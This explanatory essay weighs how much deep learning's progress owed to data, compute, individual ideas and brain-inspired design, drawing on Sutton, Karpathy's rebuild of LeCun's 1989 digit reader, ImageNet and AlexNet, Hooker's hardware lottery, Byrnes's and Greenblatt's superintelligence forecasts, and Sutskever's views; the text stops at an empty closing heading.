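# Whether progress in deep learning has needed data, compute and guidance from the brain

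## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. Its programs learn from examples. Since about 2010, their developers have given them vastly more examples and computing power, and the programs have become far more capable. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from the added examples and computing power, how much from new ideas, and how much from what biologists have learned about the brain.

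Newcomers often meet this dispute as the question of whether a few brilliant people could have produced today's AI by thought alone, much as Einstein is popularly said to have predicted gravitational waves (ripples in space and time that moving masses give off) with little more than pencil and paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave a well-known version of the Einstein story in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). He argued that Einstein had almost no experimental data to go on when he devised general relativity, his theory of gravity. The exception was a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which Yudkowsky believed Einstein used only to check the finished theory. He attributed the rest to several years of "armchair reasoning". But Yudkowsky adds that Einstein still depended on data, because he inferred what a law of gravity ought to look like from the other known laws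 of physics. So the claim is that Einstein needed very few new observations beyond the many that already supported those laws.

The history matters because people use it to forecast. If past advances had to wait for bigger computers, the next ones probably will too, and outsiders can predict them by counting chips. By contrast, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a yet-undiscovered method could train human-level AI from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card. Getting from that method's first impressive results to superhuman ability might then take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake.

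### Networks, training, data and compute

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, which researchers call neurons after the cells in the brain. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where f is usually a curve rather than a straight line. The same network can read handwriting with one set of weights and produce noise with another. Units usually sit in layers, and a network with many layers is called deep, which gives deep learning its name. Researchers have not settled how many layers a deep network needs. Schmidhuber (2014), in the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that he asked experts where shallow learning ends and got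 no conclusive answer.

Training is the search for good weights. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, uses the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives out ten probabilities, one for each digit. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Suppose the network sees a picture of a 2 and gives "2" a probability of 0.3, when the right answer is 1. The error measures how far off the network was. One standard choice is half the squared difference, here ½ × 0.7² = 0.245. Training then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next picture. If the same 2 later gets a probability of 0.9, its error has dropped to 0.005. Developers hope the network will also recognise 2s it has never seen. To find out which way to change each of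 millions of weights, they use backpropagation, which calculates how the error changes with every weight in one backward pass through the network.

Data means the training examples, which are labelled pictures for the digit reader and mostly text for a chatbot. Developers count text in tokens, or word fragments (four tokens make about three English words). Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2, released in 2019, on 4 billion tokens, and GPT-4, released in 2023, on almost 13 trillion, more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia.

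Compute means the amount of calculation used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Hardware speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. A high-end gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 3090, performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed, according to Our World in Data's figures. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same card some 450,000 years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) puts the record-setting systems of 2009 at around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which the card could do in under ten seconds.

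The growth between those two points was uneven. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the compute in record-setting systems doubled about every 20 months from 1952 to 2009, and then about every 7 months until 2016. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the biggest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than twenty training runs of GPT-4's size a month.

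Data and compute tend to rise together, since more examples take more calculation to process, and learning from them takes a larger network. Developers measure a network's size by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, nearly all of which are weights. Scale means the amount of data and compute, and the size of network they allow.

Biological guidance is the use of findings or beliefs about brains and neurons to choose a design. Calling a network's units "neurons" is not evidence of such guidance, nor is a resemblance to the brain that someone notices after the design works. A clear example of biological guidance is the Neocognitron, a 1979 network that Kunihiko Fukushima built around what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of the cat.

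### Invention, demonstration and payoff

An advance passes through three stages: invention, when someone writes the method down; demonstration, when a test shows that it works; and payoff, when it beats the alternatives at something people want. Decades can separate the stages, and each may need different inputs.

Suppose a schoolteacher in 1890 works out a formula that forecasts tomorrow's rain from today's air pressure in a hundred towns. To do this she needs a pencil and some idea of how weather moves. She tests a smaller version on a month of old readings for three towns, copied from an almanac. She does the sums on Sundays and finds that the formula does better than chance. Nobody uses it, because with three towns it is less accurate than the local fishermen, who look at the sky. With a hundred towns it would beat them, but the sums take her four days, too long to forecast the next day's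 rain. Sixty years later, a weather office with telephones and a calculating machine can run her formula before breakfast, and the fishermen buy radios to hear the forecasts.

In this story, only the payoff needed fast calculation. The invention and the demonstration did not, though the demonstration took some free Sundays. A historian who says that forecasting had to wait for machines and another who says that it took a clever schoolteacher can both be right, and they may argue without noticing that they are talking about different stages.

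In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in an image recognition contest. It scored 85 percent, ten percentage points above the previous year's winner. *Understanding AI* points out that AlexNet differed little in design from the networks that the French computer scientist Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s. One that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that LeCun in 1989 would have found AlexNet's design and training method "extremely recognizable".

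This family of network designs took two decades to succeed on photographs, but it was useful for reading cheques much sooner. Banks were using LeCun's networks by the mid-1990s, and at one point his system read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. The designs worked on small images of digits with the hardware of the 1990s, and on photographs with the hardware and data of 2012. A claim that a method "didn't work until" some date is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

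### Necessary, helpful and sufficient

People also mean claims of very different strength when they say that progress "took" data, or genius, or neuroscience.

An input is necessary for a stage if nobody could have reached that stage without it. A single team that got there without the input would disprove such a claim. To be testable, the claim must also specify an amount of the input and the methods available. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that by 2019, newer designs could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, partly because they needed fewer passes through the training images and partly because each pass took less calculation. So AlexNet's compute was not necessary for its accuracy given the methods of 2019, though it may well have been given those of 2012. The factor of 44 doesn't settle whether anyone in 2012 could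 have found the later methods without the experiments that bigger machines made possible.

An input is sufficient if the stage follows once the input is in place, so the evidence against sufficiency is a period when the input was present and the stage did not follow. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the contest that AlexNet won, came out in 2009. Nvidia had announced CUDA, the software that opened its graphics cards to uses other than graphics, in 2006. Yet the contest's winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, an older technique without deep networks, and barely improved on earlier work. A large dataset and fast chips were not enough in those two years, and the jump came when someone used both to train a deep network. A defender of data and compute can fairly reply that the three years between ImageNet and AlexNet were a short delay. Claims of sufficiency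 therefore need a time limit, because without one any failure can be explained as a delay.

The same test applies to genius, where the evidence is lopsided. Yudkowsky warns that history passes down the names of those who reached the truth first, often on the least evidence, and he tells readers to remember the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. Einstein's success shows that reasoning with little new data can sometimes be enough. To show that brilliance is sufficient, we would have to count the equally brilliant people who reasoned the same way and failed.

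"Helpful" is the weakest of the three words and the hardest to refute. An input is helpful if the stage comes sooner or with fewer resources because of it. No single case can disprove that, but a comparison in which people did just as well without the input would count against it. Researchers can often run this comparison for a component of a program by removing it, training again and seeing how much worse the result is, which is called an ablation. Nobody can rerun the 1970s to see what Fukushima would have done without knowing about the cat's visual cortex, so claims that biology helped, or that it didn't, rest on what the inventors read and wrote at the time.

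### The three positions

One view is that data and compute set the pace of progress, and that workable ideas were seldom scarce but advances came only when there was enough data and computing power. The best-known text on this side is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation prove the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

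According to the view that ideas determine the pace of progress, a few gifted people found the key methods with little data or compute, and researchers later exploited those methods at scale. Byrnes extends this view to future progress, proposing that an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" would make today's quantities of compute unnecessary.

People who think deep learning needs guidance from the brain argue that researchers took important designs from biology and will need to take more. They usually cite the work of the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on the visual cortex, which Schmidhuber credits with inspiring later deep networks for images.

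A person can hold more than one of these positions. Byrnes offers the human cortex as proof that a better learning method exists, which puts him in two camps. Sutton grants that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but objects that in practice they tend to. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the ImageNet project, described 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and graphics-card computing came together for the first time.

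### Timeline

The dates up to 1995 come from Schmidhuber, who warns that his survey is probably biased by his familiarity with his own group's work (the 1995 entry is his group's). The later dates come from Understanding AI, Our World in Data and Lee.

- 1943: Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts describe networks of artificial neurons, which do not yet learn.
- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt publishes a simple network that learns from labelled examples.
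- 1962: Hubel and Wiesel report on the "simple" and "complex" cells of the cat's visual cortex.
- 1970: Seppo Linnainmaa sets out efficient backpropagation in a master's thesis that does not mention neural networks.
- 1979: Fukushima presents the Neocognitron, a deep network for images.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation for neural networks.
- 1995: The LSTM appears, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory over long spans.
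- 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest.
- 2017: Ashish Vaswani and colleagues publish the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots.
- 2020: Jared Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws for language models, formulas for how error falls as compute, data or model size grows.
- 2026: On Lee's forecast, the Colossus 2 data centre can do over forty GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the year's end.

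## The case that data and compute set the pace

Sutton bases his argument on the falling price of computation. A research project usually ends before computers have become much faster, so researchers work as if their supply of compute were fixed. Then about the only way to improve a program is to build in human expertise, such as what chess masters know about chess. This does improve the program, and it pleases the researchers. But when compute becomes far cheaper some years later, their program benefits little from the extra compute, while a plainer program that searches through more possibilities or learns from more examples improves with every new machine.

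He illustrates this with four fields. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves on special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later the same approach succeeded in the board game Go, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored a speech recognition contest in which statistical programs that did much more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped programming computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes and turned to neural networks.

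Sutton chose these fields himself and doesn't look for exceptions. A more serious objection is that somebody had to come up with the ideas of deep search and self-play. Sutton partly concedes this, writing that progress in speech came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". So his essay is really advice to look for ideas whose results keep improving as compute grows. He doesn't say how hard such ideas are to find. Hardware sets the pace if they are easy enough to find that somebody has one ready whenever the hardware arrives, but if they are rare, cheap compute may go unused for years.

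### Data first

Other researchers emphasise data where Sutton emphasises compute. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) advised people who work on language to stop hoping for theories as neat as those of physics. They point out that even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. In speech recognition and translation, they had seen simple models with a lot of data outperform elaborate models with less. With enough examples, even memorising is a good policy, because a program trained on a thousand examples of a phrase and its translation can translate that phrase without any grammar.

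The main example in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) was a collection of a trillion words that Google had gathered from web pages, including misspellings. The paper suggested that this collection held everything a program would need for some tasks, if researchers could find a way to extract it. GPT-2 was later trained on 4 billion tokens, well under one percent of Google's trillion words, yet it wrote more fluent English than any program of 2009. The earlier programs were therefore held back by a lack of compute, a method, or both, rather than a lack of text.

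Jack Morris, a language model researcher, takes the argument furthest in a 2025 essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He counts four breakthroughs since 2012 and matches each with a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, and Transformers were trained on text from the web. The third breakthrough came from training chatbots on people's judgements of what good text is, and the fourth, in 2024, from training them on results from programs, such as calculators, that can check an answer. Morris argues that the methods behind all four existed in some form by the 1990s.

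Morris guesses that without the Transformer, researchers would have learned from web text with some other design, perhaps the older LSTM. His evidence is a team that built a language model on a rival design, adjusted it in hundreds of ways over a year or so, and ended up about level with a Transformer trained on the same data. He concludes that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. A tie between two designs can't show that, since a third might beat both, and the year of expert adjustment itself involved ideas. The dates also weaken his case, because people had been putting text on the web for more than twenty years when the Transformer appeared, so in his second case the method came after the data.

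### A digit reader from 1989

The best evidence that data and compute set the pace is the 26-year gap between 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, and AlexNet's victory in 2012. If the methods were nearly ready in 1986, something else must have been missing, and fast chips and big datasets are the obvious candidates.

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) gives some idea of how ready the methods were. The researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office. They used 7,291 digits for training and another 2,007 for testing, each shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, the network misread 5.0 percent of the test digits but only 0.14 percent of the training digits. A gap like that is a sign of overfitting,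 in which a network learns the quirks of its examples along with what they have in common, and the standard remedy is to train on more examples.

The team didn't have more examples, so it made up for some of them in the network's design. Each unit in the first layer took its input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and 64 units with different patches all used the same 25 weights. Together they acted as one small detector, perhaps for a slanting stroke, applied across the whole picture. This arrangement is called a convolution, and Fukushima's brain-inspired Neocognitron used a similar one. Because so many connections shared a weight, the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 parameters. LeCun and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network of 10,690 connections, each with its own weight, which misclassified 8.1 percent of the test digits. With the same training digits and about as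 many parameters, the convolutional design cut the errors by almost two fifths.

The convolutional network was more accurate than its rival, but it had six times as many connections and so needed about six times as much multiplication for each digit. Convolution turned extra compute into accuracy, as Sutton recommends, but it also relied on human knowledge about pictures that was built in by hand, which he warns against. Sutton admits that modern vision networks still use it.

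The same group soon got better results with fewer parameters. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues describe a version with 2,578 parameters, about a quarter as many as before. To keep its errors down to 1 percent, this version had to reject 9 percent of the handwritten digits as too hard to classify, compared with 12.1 percent for the earlier one. (It had also trained on some printed digits, which may have helped.) They wrote that a network without such restrictions would need so many parameters that it would do poorly on digits it hadn't seen.

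### The same network with modern methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to find out how much 33 years of research could improve it. A student exercise, Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), is based on his post. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on the Sun workstation. The original digits seem to be lost, so he used digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to the same size. His copy misread 4.09 percent of its test digits, and he compared his later changes with that figure rather than the original 5.0 percent.

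First he kept the network's size and the number of training digits the same, and added newer methods one after another. Then he went back to the 1989 methods and trained on about seven times as many digits. Finally he combined the newer methods with the larger set of digits.

| Version | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| + a newer measure of error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
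| + a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| + random shifts of each digit by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Newer methods with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Karpathy cut the errors by about 60 percent with all the newer methods together, and by a third with seven times the data alone.

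With the network's size held fixed, 33 years of ideas improved performance more than a sevenfold increase in data did, which counts against the view that only data matters. The ideas needed only modest extra compute and would have lengthened training on the 1989 workstation from 3 days to nearly 12. But the biggest single gain came from shifting the digits, which imitates having more of them. A sevenfold increase is also small compared with the growth of big image collections since 1989, which Karpathy estimates at about 100,000-fold. He picked his changes while watching the test score, which probably makes them look slightly better than they are.

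After these changes, Karpathy found no others that helped. Several later inventions matter only in much larger networks, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have got stuck without a bigger computer.

Karpathy's experiment can't show whether anyone could have found the newer methods in 1989, because he already knew them. Researchers at the time would have had to search for them, and each attempt would have taken three days. Karpathy could have made nearly 3,000 attempts on his laptop in that time. A lack of compute may therefore have slowed the discovery of new methods as well as their use, which is a stronger claim than people usually make about compute.

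### ImageNet and AlexNet

According to Understanding AI, LeCun could not have built AlexNet in the early 1990s because no chip of the time was powerful enough to train it and he would not have had enough images.

Fei-Fei Li supplied the images. During her doctorate she had put together 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, checking them herself over a few months. She had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied collections. When she moved to Princeton in 2007, she set out to cover every kind of object that people commonly encounter. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept only countable things, such as ambulances and zucchini, which left almost 22,000 categories. A mentor told her that she had "taken this idea way too far".

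Li planned to hire students to check the pictures that Google's image search found, until she and Jia Deng, a graduate student, worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small jobs for pay, cut that to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures, and the cost nearly ruined her lab. The collection was ready in 2009, and the conference that accepted her paper put it in a poster session.

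ImageNet could hardly have appeared much earlier. Li needed a web full of photographs, a search engine to find them and a crowd of paid workers to check them, and Amazon had launched Mechanical Turk only a couple of years before. This is good evidence that the dataset had to wait for the right tools. But other people had the same tools and didn't build one like it. Li recalls that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data". She was acting on a hunch about what would matter, which most of her colleagues thought was wrong, so people who think that ideas set the pace can also cite ImageNet.

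The chips were also on sale before many people wanted them for deep learning. Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia's graphics cards, or GPUs, in 2009. The results surprised Hinton so much that he told a thousand researchers to buy the cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and Nvidia refused. For AlexNet, he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever got two GTX 580s, cards made for video games.

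Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days on those two cards. They trained on the contest's share of ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if the right one was not among them. The version of AlexNet that won in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winners thought they could improve on this "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

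But the hardware alone would not have been enough. The team wrote in the same paper that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units, which passed their sum through an S-shaped curve. AlexNet's units output the sum itself if it was positive and zero if it was not, or f(x) = max(0, x). A smaller network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the older units. At the rate of Moore's law, the forecast by the engineer Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, a sixfold gain would take about five years. Karpathy found that the same change on its own made no substantial difference to the little digit reader, so some ideas seem to help only at scale.

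Overfitting was the other problem, because even 1.2 million photographs were too few for 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues dealt with it by training on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph and by using dropout, then a new technique. Without the copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also kept convolution, for much the same reason as LeCun's team in 1989. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that a network for photographs needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we don't have".

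So the methods of 1989 still needed some work. AlexNet's differences from LeCun's early networks included simpler units and dropout, two of the changes on Karpathy's list. But these two were modest compared with the thousandfold growth in parameters since 1998, and it is hard to see how the success on photographs could have come without new chips and data.

### Counting the delays

AlexNet is one case. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six celebrated advances and recorded how old the key algorithm and key dataset were at the time of each.

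| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

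In Wissner-Gross's comparison, AI breakthroughs came on average about 18 years after their algorithms were proposed and a little under 3 years after their datasets became available. He suggests that good algorithms often go unused until someone provides the data, and that datasets may therefore have been the limiting factor.

He chose only six cases, all of them successes, from what he calls the "most publicized" advances of thirty years. To know whether new datasets tend to lead to breakthroughs, we would also need to count the datasets that didn't.

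The way he dates algorithms and datasets favours his conclusion. In five of the six cases the program used what he calls "a variant" of the old algorithm, so he dates the algorithm from a much earlier version and the dataset from its release. GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as 25 years old because convolutional networks go back to 1989, although GoogLeNet also used dropout, which was about two years old. If he had dated each algorithm from its last important improvement, the gap between 18 and 3 years might have shrunk a good deal. In the translation case, Google gathered the text in the same year as the breakthrough. A company that collects data for a project will have new data when the project succeeds.

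He also doesn't account for hardware. At one doubling every two years, chips improve about 500-fold in 18 years, so slow progress in hardware could explain the long delays just as well as a lack of data. For example, Wissner-Gross names a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games as Deep Blue's key dataset, while Sutton credits Deep Blue's victory to deep search on special hardware and says that learning played no big part in it. The age of the dataset can't settle whether data or compute mattered more, but an ablation that measured how well Deep Blue played without the grandmaster games could.

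### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, agrees that hardware often decided which ideas won, but she doesn't think the winners were necessarily the best. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of the day.

Her main example is deep learning, which had to wait for suitable hardware. An ordinary computer's central processor (CPU) works through its instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a single channel. A neural network mostly requires huge numbers of simple multiplications that don't depend on each other, and graphics cards are good at doing these in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four graphics cards. Engineers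 had tried to build special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but there was too little demand to fund their development. Graphics cards already had a market because people bought them to play games.

Hooker overstates slightly when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. LeCun's digit reader had three layers between input and output and learned on an ordinary workstation in three days. The obstacles were speed and cost, which became more serious as networks grew. Graphics chips have no advantage on a network as small as LeCun's. When Karpathy ran his copy of the digit reader on an A100, a powerful Nvidia chip for data centres, it trained more slowly than on his laptop, most likely because a tiny network that takes one digit at a time gives the chip too little to do at once. Training speed therefore depends on how well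 the calculation suits the chip as well as on the amount of compute.

LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, makes a similar point about the whole field, calling the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". One early example he gives is the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of the 1950s, in which motors turned the electrical dials that served as its weights.

People who believe that compute sets the pace can accept nearly all of this, but it weakens the lesson that Sutton draws from his four fields. He observes that methods which exploit computation beat the others, and concludes that they are the most effective. But if the available machines favour some methods over others, the methods that lost weren't necessarily worse. Researchers may have dropped a good idea because no available chip suited it.

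Hooker's candidate for such an idea is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution does. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on the graphics cards and other specialized chips that researchers now use. Nobody knows how good it would have become on hardware designed for it, and Hooker concedes that such questions are hard to answer. She explains convincingly how a better idea could lose, but she doesn't show that capsule networks, or any other modern idea that lost, were better.

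Datasets and contests can favour some ideas in the same way. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 paper that extends Hooker's argument, describes how a popular type of model attracts more researchers, who tune it and improve its results further, so part of its lead comes from the attention. The Transformer is the most obvious candidate for such a model today. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if chip makers design mainly for Transformers, researchers may neglect other ways of generating text that might be better in the long run.

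Researchers have some influence over which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, to help create a market for it. But the cost of developing chips limits this influence. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it is profitable only if people keep using it for more than three years. Because of that risk, manufacturers will usually design chips for methods that already work.

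## The case that a few people's ideas set the pace

Chip makers can only design for methods that already exist. Steven Byrnes expects the decisive method to be one that nobody has invented yet, and he thinks it will run on chips that people already own. If he is right, huge data centres are an expensive way to make up for not having that method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes a small group that, in two years at most, takes an obscure program from results hardly anyone cares about to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

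### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes takes it to be more or less a single learning method that starts from random connections. Even if he is wrong about that, he argues, the design of the whole brain has to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Evolution also had little time to change that design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain to survive on the African savannah and later to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple general learning method exists.

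Nobody knows what the method is. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex's six layers. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let programmers simulate the cortex and get a program that could learn languages, do science and run companies. Existing simulations are far more limited, so nobody has found the method yet. His last premise is that large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 use the wrong kind of method and will never reach superintelligence, whatever their developers add. He says he won't argue for this premise in the post.

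Byrnes also doesn't defend his figure of one gaming card, apart from linking to an earlier essay. He says too that the new method would need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that each do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he expects. The gaming card in Our World in Data's figures would take about 18 years. To train in one year on that card, the method would have to cut GPT-4's compute about 18,000-fold, so the single-card claim is much stronger than the thousandfold one.

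His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on a difference in how LLMs and brain-like programs learn. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like program would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Once a lot of work has brought such a program to the level of a skilled human, getting it far beyond that level takes little more. Byrnes therefore expects most of the research to come before a brain-like program does anything impressive. If developers got stuck after that, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

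Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI without finding the method, but Byrnes answers that people sometimes miss simple ideas for years, such as wheels on suitcases. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has long gone unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and its proof may still turn out to be short. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that an undiscovered idea must be complicated. It also shows that the small size of the genome limits how long a description of the method can be, but not how long people will need to find it. Byrnes guesses it will take 5 to 25 years, though he adds "who knows".

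### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the main reply beneath the post. He expects people to find a weaker and more wasteful version of the new method first, and to combine it with LLMs. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster of chips to train a program that automates large parts of AI research, and will do so more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The change might still be fast, but people would see it coming.

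Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means a short development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developing it took many years of research. He also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took years to improve from the level of good amateurs to that of champions. From what DeepMind published about its self-taught Go programs, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

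That range would matter little if Byrnes is right about the gaming card, because a small company can buy 300 such cards, but it matters if the first working version already needs a large data centre. The two men therefore differ mainly over how wasteful the first version will be.

Greenblatt suggested that developers could get an early version working sooner by training it partly on human text. Byrnes replied that imitation would interfere with learning, because people who hear something they don't understand ask what it means, and they would learn less if something in their brains made them repeat the words instead. Greenblatt answered that people do learn by imitation, and that developers only need to find some way of using the text.

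Another commenter said that evolution builds a brain in small steps, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so the brain's method might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out. A third commenter pointed out that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until they add the last piece. Byrnes said that partial versions may well exist, but that they won't count as impressive until they do things that LLMs can't. This makes his forecast easier to satisfy, because as LLMs improve, a new method has to be better, and so closer to superintelligence, before anyone calls it impressive.

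During the exchange, Byrnes asked what the improvements in LLM methods had been. He gave his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), while stressing that he had never trained an LLM. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer, changes to the core learning method cut the compute needed for training less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026. As a check, he used nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from fitting the program to the chips and 8× from better training data.

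Byrnes takes this as mild support for his side, because if researchers soon get close to the best a given approach can do, they will soon do the same with a brain-like approach. But by his own rough figures, cheaper hardware and better data together account for a factor of 48, and ideas about learning and programming account for a factor of only 12.5. He would reply that a brain-like program won't depend on data and compute in this way, which is the point in dispute.

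### Sutskever on small experiments

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and later the chief scientist of OpenAI, makes a milder claim about the present. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, in November 2025, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the field had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought there were now more AI companies than ideas. Companies had liked scaling, he said, because it was a safe investment, whereas nobody can order researchers to have a good idea. But the supply of training text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

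Sutskever argued that new ideas don't need the largest computers. He pointed out that AlexNet used two graphics cards and said that the Transformer paper used between 8 and 64. He guessed that 64 cards from 2017 would equal about two of today's. But he said that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people with good ideas could run only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

Patel objected that the Transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 new ideas could tell which was the next Transformer without its bigger rivals' compute. Sutskever answered that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to convince itself and others. He has a stake in this answer, because the company had raised $3 billion, while by Patel's figures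 OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

Sutskever also argues from human learning, though more cautiously than Byrnes. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may have prepared us for that by giving us good eyesight. It can't have prepared us for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, yet people learn those well too. He takes this as a sign that people have a better general learning method than today's programs. He adds that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make the method harder to reproduce and make it less likely that a gaming card would be enough to train it.

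### How the LSTM came out of a calculation

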